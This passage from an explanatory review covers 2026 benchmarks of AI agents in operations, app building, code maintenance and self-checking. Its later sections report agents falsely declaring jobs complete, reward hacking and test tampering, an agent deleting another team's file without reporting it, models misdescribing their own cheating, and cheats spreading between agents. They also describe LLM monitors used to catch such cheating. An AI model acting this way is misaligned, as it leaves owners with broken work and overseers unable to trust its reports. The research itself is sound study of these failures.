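Tian and colleagues follow each fault through three stages, and use recorded data instead of a model to decide whether the agent passed:

- **Correlated:** the agent reported an incident that matches the fault and contains at least one of its alerts.
- **Located:** the agent named exactly the right service and the right artefact, such as the setting or program version at fault.
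- **Repaired:** the agent acted on an affected service, and the fault's symptoms went away and stayed away. This had to happen before the test software removed the fault.

The Marathon-Score combines them:

Score = 100 × (1 − d/2) × (1/N) × Σ (a + ab + abc)/3

The sum runs over all N faults. For each fault, a is 1 if the agent correlated it and 0 if not, and b and c are defined the same way for locating and repairing it. The value of d is 1 if the agent attempted a forbidden operation, such as reading protected passwords, at any point in the run, and 0 otherwise.

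If a run has 60 faults and the agent correlates 45, locates 30 of those and repairs one of the 30, its score is 100 × (45 + 30 + 1)/(3 × 60) = 100 × 76/180, or 42.2. One attempt at a forbidden operation would halve the score to 21.1, even if the system blocked the attempt. None of the methods that Tian and colleagues tested attempted a forbidden operation.

An agent with a score of 42 may therefore have repaired almost nothing. Because of the multiplication, a repair also earns no credit unless the agent has correlated and located the fault. If two agents correlate every fault and locate none, both score 33.3, even if one restores every service by rolling it back and the other does nothing. This is strange for a test of operations work, where restoring the service usually comes first. The separate repair rate is a better measure of whether an agent can repair faults.

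### A fixed set of rules in second place

The ten methods include coding agents, published research systems, and a runbook, a fixed list of responses that uses no language model. Tian and colleagues ran the other nine with two inexpensive models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The table gives each method's better score, averaged over three applications.

| Method | Model | Correlated | Located | Repaired | Score |
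|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent | Kimi K2.5 | 77.5% | 49.1% | 1.7% | 41.3 |
| Runbook | None | 65.8% | 36.4% | 2.4% | 33.5 |
| COCA | GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.4% | 25.3% | 1.1% | 28.0 |
| Orbit | GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.8% | 0.9% | 0% | 25.9 |
| ReAct | Kimi K2.5 | 69.4% | 7.9% | 0.6% | 25.4 |
| RAG | Kimi K2.5 | 42.6% | 39.8% | 0% | 23.5 |
| OpsMem | GPT-5.6 Luna | 61.3% | 3.4% | 0% | 21.0 |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.2% | 13.8% | 2.3% | 20.4 |
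| Claude Code | GPT-5.6 Luna | 40.7% | 7.0% | 0% | 14.3 |
| OpenSRE | GPT-5.6 Luna | 22.2% | 3.4% | 0% | 8.3 |

The runbook opens one incident for each part of the application named in an alert and looks up the alert type in a table. It rolls back a service that returns errors, adds copies if none are available, and restarts a crashed pod. It then reports a cause from the same table. This was enough for second place and the highest repair rate, although that rate was only 2.4%, or about four faults in three runs.

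The winner, Keep-agent, also relies on rules. It groups the alerts with Keep, an open-source alert platform, and then calls a language model once to diagnose the incidents and suggest repairs. RAG uses the same kind of model call but has the model group the alerts as well. Keep-agent scored 41.3 and RAG 23.5 with Kimi K2.5, and 31.3 and 8.2 with GPT-5.6 Luna. This is close to a controlled comparison, and it suggests that grouping alerts is better left to ordinary software, at least when the model is cheap.

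Most of the agents acted, often on the right service, but chose remedies that didn't work. ReAct, a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and using tools, took 46 actions with Kimi K2.5, 44 of them on faults that were never repaired. As more faults arrived, its reports rose from about 4 to 36 per call, while its reads of logs and other data rose only from 9 to 14.

The lower places in the ranking are uncertain. Tian and colleagues tested every method on the same faults, but only once on each application. When they gave ReAct three different sequences of faults on the same application, it scored 20.1, 7.3 and 17.0.

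Their measure of harm to customers seems even less stable. It gives the traffic affected by errors or delays as a percentage of the traffic affected in a run where nothing intervened. Orbit took no action, so it should have scored 100%, but its two results were 93% and 99%. OpsMem took only five actions in three runs with Kimi K2.5 and scored 124%. The runbook's 111% is therefore weak evidence that its many actions did harm, and the best result, 77%, is weak evidence of a benefit.

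### Why the two tests disagree

No method in SRE-Marathon repaired more than 2.4% of faults while they were active, while the weakest agent in SREGym repaired about 40%. The models explain only part of this. That weakest agent ran on Kimi K2.5, and no method using Kimi K2.5 in SRE-Marathon repaired more than 2.3%. Even the name "Claude Code" is misleading here, because in SRE-Marathon it ran on Kimi K2.5 or GPT-5.6 Luna instead of a Claude model. The conditions were also very different:

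| | SREGym | SRE-Marathon |
|---|---|---|
| Active faults | Usually one, sometimes with brief noise | About six, and up to 11 |
| What the agent receives | A failure to diagnose and repair | All alerts so far, ungrouped |
| Time to work | Up to 30 minutes | 110 seconds per call |
| Lifetime of a fault | Until the agent repairs it or the run ends | 4 to 12 minutes |
| A correct diagnosis | Passes a model's checklist | Matches the service and artefact exactly |

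In SREGym without noise, Claude Code took an average of almost 12 minutes to finish a repair, and Codex took just over six. These averages count a run that timed out as 30 minutes, so the successful repairs were faster, but many would still have been too slow for SRE-Marathon's short-lived faults.

Agents in SRE-Marathon have little time to repair a fault, as one of the few complete successes shows. Keep-agent rolled back a bad release of the checkout service about three minutes after the fault began. The service recovered at about minute eight, and the test software removed the fault at about minute ten. If the fault had been set to last six minutes, the same correct and prompt decision would have counted as a failure. On another application, Claude Code found the right service but tried two useless setting changes and a patch that the system rejected. When it finally rolled the service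 back, only two minutes remained.

Tian and colleagues also ran ReAct with Kimi K2.5 on shorter schedules, where faults stayed until the end of the run. It repaired 50% of faults when there were five, 18% when there were ten, and 0.6% in the full test with about sixty. The share of faults it correlated fell less, from 80% to 73% and then 69%. The full test differed in several other ways, including how long faults lasted and how often the agent ran, so the number of faults may not explain all of the drop. The comparison between five and ten faults has fewer of these differences, and it suggests that the number of open problems matters even when faults last until the end of the run.

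Even with five faults, ReAct handled only 17% from start to finish, because it had not correctly identified the cause of most of the faults it repaired. SREGym also found that agents can often restore a service they have misdiagnosed.

### How far SRE-Marathon's results apply

Neither model in SRE-Marathon was among the most capable available. Tian and colleagues chose them because a real team would run an agent on many alerts every day and would care about the price. They set a budget of less than $8 a run, but even the most expensive method averaged $4.45. The 110-second limit was probably a tighter constraint than the budget.

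Sixty faults an hour is also far more than a typical service suffers, and the researchers say they meant the schedule as a stress test. A small online shop with two incidents a month is closer to the conditions in SREGym. SRE-Marathon is more relevant to a large company, or to a day when one failure sets off several others.

A less realistic feature of SRE-Marathon is that its faults disappear by themselves. This reflects the lower value of a late repair, but on a real site a mistyped payment address would keep blocking sales until somebody corrected it. An agent that needs 15 minutes to make the repair would be useful to the shop but would score no repairs in SRE-Marathon.

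A diagnosis also counts as wrong if it describes the right cause in words that aren't on the test's list of accepted names. This strict scoring makes the results reproducible, but it probably understates how often the agents understood a fault.

SRE-Marathon is the more demanding test of monitoring, but it supplies 44 ready-made alert rules. An agent cannot add rules, and a fault too slight to trigger any of the existing ones raises no alert. Both tests also contain a fault in every run, so they provide little evidence of how an agent behaves when nothing needs repair. An agent that regularly makes unnecessary changes to healthy services could still do well on them.

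Neither paper reports a human score, which would help most with interpreting these results. Nobody knows whether an experienced engineer, working in bursts of 110 seconds with six faults open, would score 90 or 50 on SRE-Marathon. Database work suggests a wide gap between humans and automated methods. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) cites DBA-Bench, in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of faults and the best automated method repaired 17.9%.

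### Stronger models with an hour to work

Incident-Arena, which Fu and colleagues published in October 2026, tested more capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Its 20 incidents occur in three applications that are more realistic: Saleor (a platform for online shops), a business-management program, and a chat service modelled on Slack. Agents have up to an hour for each incident, and 12 of the incidents combine several faults.

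A repair passes only if the service stays fast and free of errors for three minutes of new traffic after the agent has stopped. The repair must also survive a restart of the service, or a repeat of whatever triggered the fault, and the agent must not have damaged data or changed settings outside its job. SREGym has no restart test, so some repairs it counted as successes might not have lasted.

GPT-6 Astra did best, with 64.3% at its most successful setting. Averaged over all the levels of reasoning effort that the researchers tried, the results were:

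| Model | Incidents repaired |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% |
| GLM-5.3 | 31% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 28% |
| Grok 4.7 | 26% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 26% |

The best model repaired more than twice as many incidents as the weakest, so SRE-Marathon's results, which come from cheap models, probably understate what agents can achieve. Increasing a model's reasoning effort helped much less than switching to a better model. For the eight models with five effort settings, the success rate was 39.2% at the lowest setting and 43.8% at the highest, a difference that could be due to chance, while the highest setting cost 2.3 times as much.

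The agents in Incident-Arena also took their first correct action quickly, after a median of 3.3 minutes, and the other correct actions usually followed almost at once. At that speed, a strong model could repair some of SRE-Marathon's faults before they disappeared. There seem to be no public SRE-Marathon results from a model this strong, so it is unclear how fast such a model would be with six incidents open and no description of any of them.

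In 55% of attempts, the agent carried out every action in the reference solution, but only 59% of those attempts passed. In about half of the failures among them, the agent stopped before the service had recovered, often without clearing a backlog or duplicate records left by the fault. In nearly all the rest, the agent failed a safety check. For example, some agents fixed a limit on database connections and then raised it above the permitted maximum.

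In 595 attempts at incidents with several faults, the agent carried out only part of the solution. It declared the job complete in 549 of these attempts, though only 15 of the 595 passed. An owner relying on the agent's report would have thought that nearly all of these services were working again.

Models have improved more slowly at diagnosis alone than these repair rates might suggest. Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* (2026) adapts ITBench so that a model studies saved data from an incident and lists the components that caused it. A model that misses any cause scores zero, and each wrong suggestion lowers the score, so naming both of two causes along with two components that weren't at fault earns 50%. Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47% at the launch in May. GPT-5.6 Sol has since raised the top score to 56.2%, according to Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*.

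*ORCA-Bench* reports a lower figure on a larger set of simulated incidents, with the best models identifying the root causes only 25% of the time. Traversal, which helped to build the test, sells products for this kind of work, so it has an interest in general-purpose models doing badly. However, the test includes 195 cases without a fault, while SREGym and SRE-Marathon have no such cases.

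## Tests of building software and maintaining it through many changes

An agent repairing an injected fault has the clear goal of restoring the service to its previous state. An agent building a new site has only a description to work from, and an agent maintaining one has to keep adding what the owner asks for without breaking what customers already use. Benchmarks from 2026 test both building and maintenance. Scores for building rose sharply during the year, but the best score for repeatedly extending the same code barely changed.

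### Building a web application from a description

In *Vibe Code Bench*, Tran, Nashold and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models to build web applications from descriptions. The applications included a habit tracker, a parking-reservation site and a tool for approving purchases. Each model had up to five hours per application and could use a terminal, a browser, a database, and test versions of email and payment services.

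A separate AI agent then tested the finished application in a browser, as a customer would. One workflow for a social media site was to create an account, write a post, comment on it and sign out. Each application had between 6 and 23 workflows, and a workflow passed if at least 90% of its steps succeeded.

In March 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex passed the most workflows on the 50 held-out applications, with 61.8%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 with 57.6%. The five best models passed about 56% of workflows on average, but only 8.8% of their applications passed every workflow, and 12.8% passed none. Among applications that started, missing features caused 47% of the failed workflows, and faulty sign-up, login or user roles caused another 20%. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 71% of workflows in applications that needed no outside services, but only 30% in the seven that needed both email and payments.

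The choice of testing agent matters a lot. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Tran and colleagues used, agreed with human reviewers on 86% of steps, close to the 89–94% agreement between reviewers. GPT-5.2 agreed with the reviewers on only 36%.

Newer models do much better. On December 3, 2026, Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first with 83.5%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 second with 80.9% and Gemini 4 Neon third with 80.2%. The real improvement is probably larger, because the grading became stricter on November 23. A workflow now passes only if every step succeeds, and regrading existing applications under the new rules lowered their scores. Cheap models have improved even more. DeepSeek V3.2 passed 5% of workflows in March, while a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash now passes 75% for 58 cents per application.

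Even so, no model consistently builds applications that pass every test. The tests also don't check security, so an online shop could pass them all and still expose its customers' addresses.

*ViBench* (Zhong, Vaezipoor and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Replit, the investment firm Georgian and Carnegie Mellon University, counted only applications that were fully correct at the first attempt. In results published in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 achieved this 46% of the time and GPT-5.2 42%. Georgian's *Vibe Check* reports that by the same month the newer Claude Opus 4.8 was passing 87.8% of its tasks on new applications. That figure is not comparable with the 46%, because an application can pass most of its checks without being fully correct.

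ViBench also tested adding features to an existing application. This was easier than building from scratch when agents started from a stable reference version, but seven of the nine models did worse when extending code they had written.

### Cursor's browser

In January 2026, Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, attempted a much larger project than these applications. Goldman (2026) reported in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* that hundreds of agents running on GPT-5.2 spent a week building a web browser without human help. They worked as "planners", "workers" and "judges" on a project with millions of lines of code.

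Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that the browser "kind of works". Jonas Nelle, an engineer there, would not have replaced Chrome with it, but thought it was better than anything earlier models could have built. Goldman describes such systems as buggy, incomplete and expensive to run, with unresolved security problems. The independent researcher Simon Willison had predicted that someone would build a browser largely with AI by 2029, and was surprised to see one so soon.

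The project is good evidence that agents can keep making progress on a large piece of software for a week. It is weaker evidence about the quality of the result, since it was a single run and the published descriptions come mainly from Cursor and OpenAI, which both sell the technology. A browser may also suit agents unusually well, because public standards specify in detail how it should behave and agents can compare its output with that of existing browsers. The owner of an online shop, by contrast, usually has only a rough idea of what the next version should do, and has customers using the current one while it changes.

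### Ninety-eight chained milestones

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), first released as EvoClaw, measured what happens when agents have to build on their own work. It divided the history of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones. Each milestone is a group of related changes that together deliver one function, with about 570 lines of code on average. An agent can start a milestone only after finishing any others it depends on.

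Agents started each milestone from the original developers' code in the isolated version of the test, and from whatever they had produced so far in the chained version. Scores were above 80% in the isolated version, but the best score in the chained version was 38.0%, from Claude Opus 4.6. On scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. The milestones were the same in both versions, so their difficulty alone cannot explain the drop.

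Neither 80% nor 38% is a pass rate. The score for a milestone combines two quantities:

recall = required tests fixed / all required tests

precision = (tests fixed + 1) / (tests fixed + tests broken + 1)

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Required tests fail before the milestone and should pass after it. Broken tests passed before the milestone and should still pass, but fail after the agent's changes. An average milestone has about 17 required tests and 6,200 existing ones, so the score is very sensitive to regressions. For example, an agent that fixes 15 of 17 required tests but breaks 45 existing ones gets 88% recall, 26% precision and a score of 40%, even though it broke fewer than 1% of the existing tests.

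The share of milestones for which agents passed every test was much lower than the score. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest share, at 13.4%, while Claude Opus 4.6 reached 8.5% in the run that earned the top score. Most of the milestones that agents completed came early in a project.

Later in the sequence, the agents kept adding new features at a fairly steady rate, but unrepaired regressions accumulated. An early bug can fail tests at one milestone after another until the agent fixes it, so part of the drop to 38% comes from counting the same mistakes repeatedly. This seems fair for a web service, since customers would also keep running into the bug until somebody fixed it.

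### SWE-CI and the zero-regression rate

Continuous integration is the practice of merging small changes frequently and running automated tests on each one. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-CI*, used it to replay the history of 68 Python projects. Each of their 100 tasks starts from an old version of a project and aims for a later one. On average, 233 days and 71 commits (saved changes to the code) separate the two versions. The agents repeat a cycle of up to 20 rounds:

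1. A test system runs the later version's tests on the current code.
2. An "architect" agent studies the failures and writes up to five requirements.
3. A "programmer" agent edits the code to meet them.

The researchers measure progress by the number of tests the code passes. If the old version passes n₀ tests, the later one passes n\*, and the current code passes n, then

progress = (n − n₀) / (n\* − n₀) if n ≥ n₀

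progress = (n − n₀) / n₀ if n < n₀

If the old version passes 100 tests and the later one passes 150, code that passes 120 gets a progress score of 0.4, and code that passes 90 gets −0.1. The main score, EvoScore, averages progress over all rounds and can give later rounds more weight, which rewards code that stays easy to change.

A net gain in passing tests can hide the ones an agent broke, because an agent that fixes 30 tests and breaks 10 still gains 20. Chen and colleagues therefore also report a zero-regression rate, the share of tasks in which no change ever caused a previously passing test to fail. In the March 2026 results for 20 models, most had a rate below 0.25. Only two exceeded 0.5, both versions of Claude Opus. Claude Opus also led on EvoScore, and GLM-5 also scored well. Most models finished fewer than half of the tasks with every requirement met.

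A model can have a low zero-regression rate even if most of its changes break nothing. If it caused a regression in 7% of rounds, independently each time, it would complete 20 rounds without a regression only 23% of the time. The measure also favours caution, since an agent that changed nothing would score a perfect 1.

The benchmark's rules probably make the agents look worse than they would in normal use. Neither agent may run the tests, so the programmer has to submit each change without trying it. An agent allowed to run the tests could catch many of these regressions before anyone merged the code. The zero-regression rate is therefore a better measure of how often an agent's first draft breaks something than of how often broken code would reach production.

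Chen and colleagues also compared the agents' code with the developers' code on tasks the agents had solved. For 15 of the 20 models, the agents' code followed formatting conventions better than the developers' did. But for all 20, the agents' code scored worse on a standard maintainability index, which takes into account how complicated the logic is.

### Verbosity and structural erosion in SlopCodeBench

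*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, first published in March 2026) tracked this kind of deterioration as it happened. The benchmark has 36 programming problems divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new requirement and its own code from the previous checkpoint, but not the earlier conversation. The requirements describe only how the program should behave, so the agent chooses the internal design. It never sees the tests.

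In one problem, the agent writes a tool that searches Python files. The next checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++, and the last adds three more languages. An agent that wrote its first version only for Python will have to rewrite much of it, while one that planned for other languages can add them fairly easily.

The researchers measure two kinds of decline. Verbosity is the share of lines that are either copies of other code in the program or match a list of wasteful patterns, such as writing out by hand something that a built-in function already does. Structural erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in a few complicated functions. Each function f has a mass

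mass(f) = CC(f) × √(lines of code in f)

where CC is cyclomatic complexity, roughly the number of decisions in the function plus one. Erosion is the share of the total mass that belongs to functions with a CC above 10.

Suppose an online shop's checkout function has grown to 100 lines with a CC of 16 because the agent added a branch each time the owner asked for gift cards, discounts or a new delivery option. Its mass is 16 × 10 = 160. If the program's only other functions are two small ones with a mass of 20 each, erosion is 160/200, or 0.8.

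Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. On one problem, the main function written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints as the agent kept adding nearly identical blocks. Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 open-source Python projects, which averaged 0.34 for erosion and 0.19 for verbosity, compared with 0.68 and 0.44 for the agents' code. People's code also eroded over time, but less often, in 53% of the projects.

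The paper also finds that erosion grows about five times as fast per checkpoint in agents' code as per sampled commit in the open-source projects. This comparison is less convincing because a checkpoint adds a whole feature to a small program, while a commit may change only a few lines of a very large one, which would hardly affect its average.

No agent completed any problem from start to finish. GPT-5.5 did best of the 15 models in the paper. It passed every test, including those carried over from earlier checkpoints, at 14.8% of checkpoints.

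One of the paper's experiments is evidence against the idea that messy code caused the failures. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 to avoid verbose and overcomplicated code, its erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but its success rate also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. The instructions made the code cleaner from the start but did little to slow its decline in later checkpoints. Cleaner code might still help over more than the three to eight checkpoints in a problem, or when a person has to read it.

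### What scores on isolated bug fixes leave out

SWE-bench Verified is a widely used test in which an agent fixes bugs from open-source Python projects, each as a separate task. By June 16, 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 95.0% on it, according to Digital Applied (2026). Models with similar scores on such tests can perform very differently on other work. MiniMax M2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were 2.8 percentage points apart on SWE-bench, but Tran and colleagues found a gap of 42.7 points when the two models built web applications.

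Part of the reason is that a bug report describes a specific problem in a program that mostly works, and the average fix in the original SWE-bench is about 33 lines. An agent building an application has to decide what the parts are and make the login, database and payments work together.

The other part is that the test discards the agent's code after each fix and starts again from code that experienced developers wrote. A quick patch and a well-designed one earn the same mark if both pass the current tests, and the agent never has to extend either. The isolated version of SWE-Milestone works the same way, and scores on it exceed 80%. The best score falls to 38% when the only change is that the agent's code carries over from one task to the next.

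Bug-fixing scores are still somewhat informative, since capable models tend to do better on all of these tests. In SWE-CI, newer models consistently beat older ones from the same company. But a shop owner can't use a high bug-fixing score to predict how many changes an agent can make before something stops working.

### Results from models released since mid-2026

The papers on SWE-CI and SWE-Milestone cover only models from early 2026 or before. Snorkel AI's public leaderboard, *SlopCode Bench*, lists more recent results for SlopCodeBench. The table shows selected scores as of November 21, 2026. Core tests check only the behaviour that the requirements explicitly state or show.

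| Model and reasoning effort | Passed all tests | Passed core tests | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, high | 9.7% | 67.3% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 72.4% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 74.0% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 71.9% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
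| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 66.3% | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Open-source projects | – | – | 0.34 | 0.19 |

The best result has risen from 14.8% to 16.3% of checkpoints (from 29 to 32), which could easily be chance. Code quality has changed more. At extra-high effort, GPT-6 Astra's code is slightly less verbose than the average open-source project, though the two figures may not be exactly comparable because Snorkel AI lists more wasteful patterns than the paper did. The code's erosion is still well above the human average. At higher effort, both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra wrote less eroded code but passed about the same number of checkpoints.

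The low success rates may partly reflect how strict the test is. An agent fails a checkpoint if it mishandles a single edge case that it had to infer, and that failure can carry over to every later checkpoint. Orlanski and colleagues checked that every problem was solvable in principle, but they report no scores for human programmers, so it is unclear how far these models fall below a good engineer.

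When they passed every test of the newest requirement, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 were about equally likely to fail a test of an older one. GPT-6 Astra passed all the new tests at 62 checkpoints, but at 30 of those (48%) it failed at least one test from an earlier checkpoint, either because it had broken a working feature or because the feature had never worked properly. For GPT-5.5, the figure was 26 of 55 (47%).

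## Tests of whether agents check their work and report it truthfully

An agent that makes mistakes can still run a service unattended if something catches them before they do much harm. An engineer who reads every change catches some of them. Once the agent can deploy without that review, the only checks left are its own and those built into the systems around it. How much autonomy is safe therefore depends on how many errors these checks catch and whether the agent has really finished the jobs it reports as finished.

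### How errors add up over a long job

Suppose a job takes 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance of getting the whole job right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Now suppose a check after each step catches four errors in five, and the agent puts those right. The error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and the chance of success rises to 0.99²⁰, or 82%. In general,

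P = (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

where e is the error rate per step, c is the share of errors that the agent catches and corrects, and n is the number of steps. With e at 5%, the results are:

| Share of errors corrected | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 8% |
| Half | 60% | 28% |
| Four in five | 82% | 61% |
| 95% | 95% | 88% |

Without checks, an agent would reach 82% only if it made one-fifth as many errors. A good check can therefore help as much as a far better model, and it matters more as jobs get longer.

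Real errors are rarely independent. An agent that misreads the request at step 2 will probably get several later steps wrong too. This concentrates the errors in fewer jobs, so more jobs finish without errors than the formula predicts. But the same misreading can mislead the agent when it checks its work. The formula also assumes that corrections never cause new faults, which is optimistic given how often agents broke working features in SWE-CI and SWE-Milestone.

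### What each kind of check can miss

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own tests | Code that doesn't do what the agent intended | Misunderstandings, and cases the agent didn't think of |
| Hidden tests, which the agent can't read or edit | Code that only satisfies the visible tests | Anything the tests' author left out |
| A second agent's review | Slips in the code and obvious cheating | Faults that appear only when the parts run together, and errors both agents make |
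| Health checks in production | Crashes, error messages and slow pages | A page that loads quickly and shows the wrong price |
| Gradual release to some users | Faults under real traffic, before most users meet them | Rare or slow faults, and damage to data that all users share |
| Measured user outcomes | Changes that work as intended but put customers off | Small effects, and the reason for a fall in sales |

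*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of detecting cheating by coding agents: hidden tests, which are meant to expose code written to fit the visible ones; a language model acting as judge; and software that detects edits to test files. The agents were given programming problems in a setting that made cheating easy, for example by writing the expected answers into the code or editing the test files. When checked against human review, the judge was highly effective in clear cases, and hidden tests added very little. However, hidden tests also catch honest mistakes, which a judge looking for cheating might ignore.

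Less clear cases are harder to judge. Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspection and AI judges can both be unreliable. Efroni instead plants shortcuts in the tasks so that software can detect when an agent takes one. Weber and Taneja's planted errors, meant for human reviewers, could test a reviewing agent in the same way.

Gradual release limits the damage from a fault but doesn't detect it. A person or program still has to compare users who have the new version with users who don't, and a small shop may have too few users for this. The hypothetical shop with 10,000 visitors a day gets about 300 orders. If it shows a new checkout page to 1% of visitors, it can expect three orders a day from them, and on about one day in twenty it would get none even if the page worked. If it shows the page to 10%, four hours without an order from them would be strong evidence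 of a fault, and the shop would have lost about five sales.

Combining checks helps most when they miss different errors. Two checks that each catch 80% of errors will together catch 96% if their misses are unrelated, but only 80% if they miss the same errors. Having the same model review a change twice is therefore likely to help less than having it review the change once and placing a test order.

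### When one agent writes both the fix and the test

Suppose the shop's owner asks for 10% off orders over $50, meaning 10% off the goods. The agent writes code that also takes 10% off the delivery charge. A customer who buys $100 of goods with $10 delivery should pay $100, but the code charges $99. The agent then writes a test for this order and works out the expected total from its own reading of the request. It gets $99, so the test passes.

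This test would still catch a typing error that charged the customer $9.90. But it only compares the code with the agent's intended change, which was itself wrong. The later checks are unlikely to help, because the page loads, payments go through, and the extra discount, if it affects sales at all, probably raises them.

Shared errors like this can undo much of the benefit of checking. Suppose half of the agent's errors are misunderstandings, which its tests never catch, and the tests catch four in five of the others. The tests then catch only 40% of all errors, and the chance of completing 20 steps correctly is 54% instead of 82%.

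The remedy is to get the expected answer from somewhere else. The owner could write down one or two worked examples before the agent starts, which takes a minute and no programming. A second agent could also write tests from the owner's request without seeing the code. That helps with careless mistakes, but a second copy of the same model may well misread an ambiguous request in the same way.

### Preference for first attempts

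An agent could also reread its work and look for ways to improve it, but evidence from the research group Epoch AI suggests that models don't do this well. Epoch tests models on its staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, which requires them to gather context and use tools. It grades the results by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

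In November, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reported on six models, including newer versions of those two. None met Epoch's standard for its employees. The models tended to rely on their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

An agent with these habits is a poor final judge of its own repair, and may choose the worse fix when comparing its own with an engineer's. The problem is probably smaller in operations than in research or design, because a test order either goes through or doesn't, so the agent's preference matters less. It is more serious for questions such as whether a redesigned page is clearer, because the agent has only its own opinion until customers respond.

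### Gray Swan's measurements of cheating

Some false reports of success come from agents that satisfy the check without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. In December 2026, the AI-security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models, and each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). The table shows selected results.

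| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The order near the top is uncertain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be close to that of either GPT-6.2 Sol or Gemini 4 Neon. But the difference between the top and the bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. Rates also vary a lot between models from the same company, so an owner whose platform switches to a new model can't assume the old model's record still applies.

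Gray Swan counts false reports as cheating, along with tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a cache that several teams shared. It would have passed a check on free space, but it had deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and it finished without filing a report.

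These rates don't directly predict how often agents fail at work, because an agent can only cheat if the task contains a shortcut, and many real tasks may not. They also leave out honest mistakes. Many of the agents in Incident-Arena that declared partial repairs complete may simply have stopped checking too early, but an owner would have received a false report either way.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or working out the answer from nearby data. The lowest cheating rate among the models was 0%.

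Asking an agent afterwards what it did is a weak safeguard. Britain's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in its tests of hacking skills, which it defined as going outside the permitted scope or breaking an explicit rule. All five models cheated, and when asked about it, they said their behavior was wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Another language model detected the cheating by reading each agent's reasoning and actions from start to finish. Because this monitor can miss cases, the institute treats the cheating rates it measured as lower bounds. An owner who wants to know what an agent did should therefore keep the full record of its actions as well as its summary.

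### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents may copy a teammate's cheat even after a check has caught it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

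Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected", and 34% still cheated after an AI reviewer had turned one down. Cheating also carried over to new problems. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a different problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing.

The instruction about visible tests may have encouraged some of this, since an agent could read it as permission. The result still matters because several companies now let their agents consult notes and past pull requests. A rejected fix in those notes is meant as a warning, but a later agent may treat it as an example to follow. Recording why the fix was wrong and leaving out the code would be safer.

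### Teams that never test the whole program

Companies often divide maintenance among several agents, which can leave nobody checking the result. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to single agents and to teams, using five Claude models. One job was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

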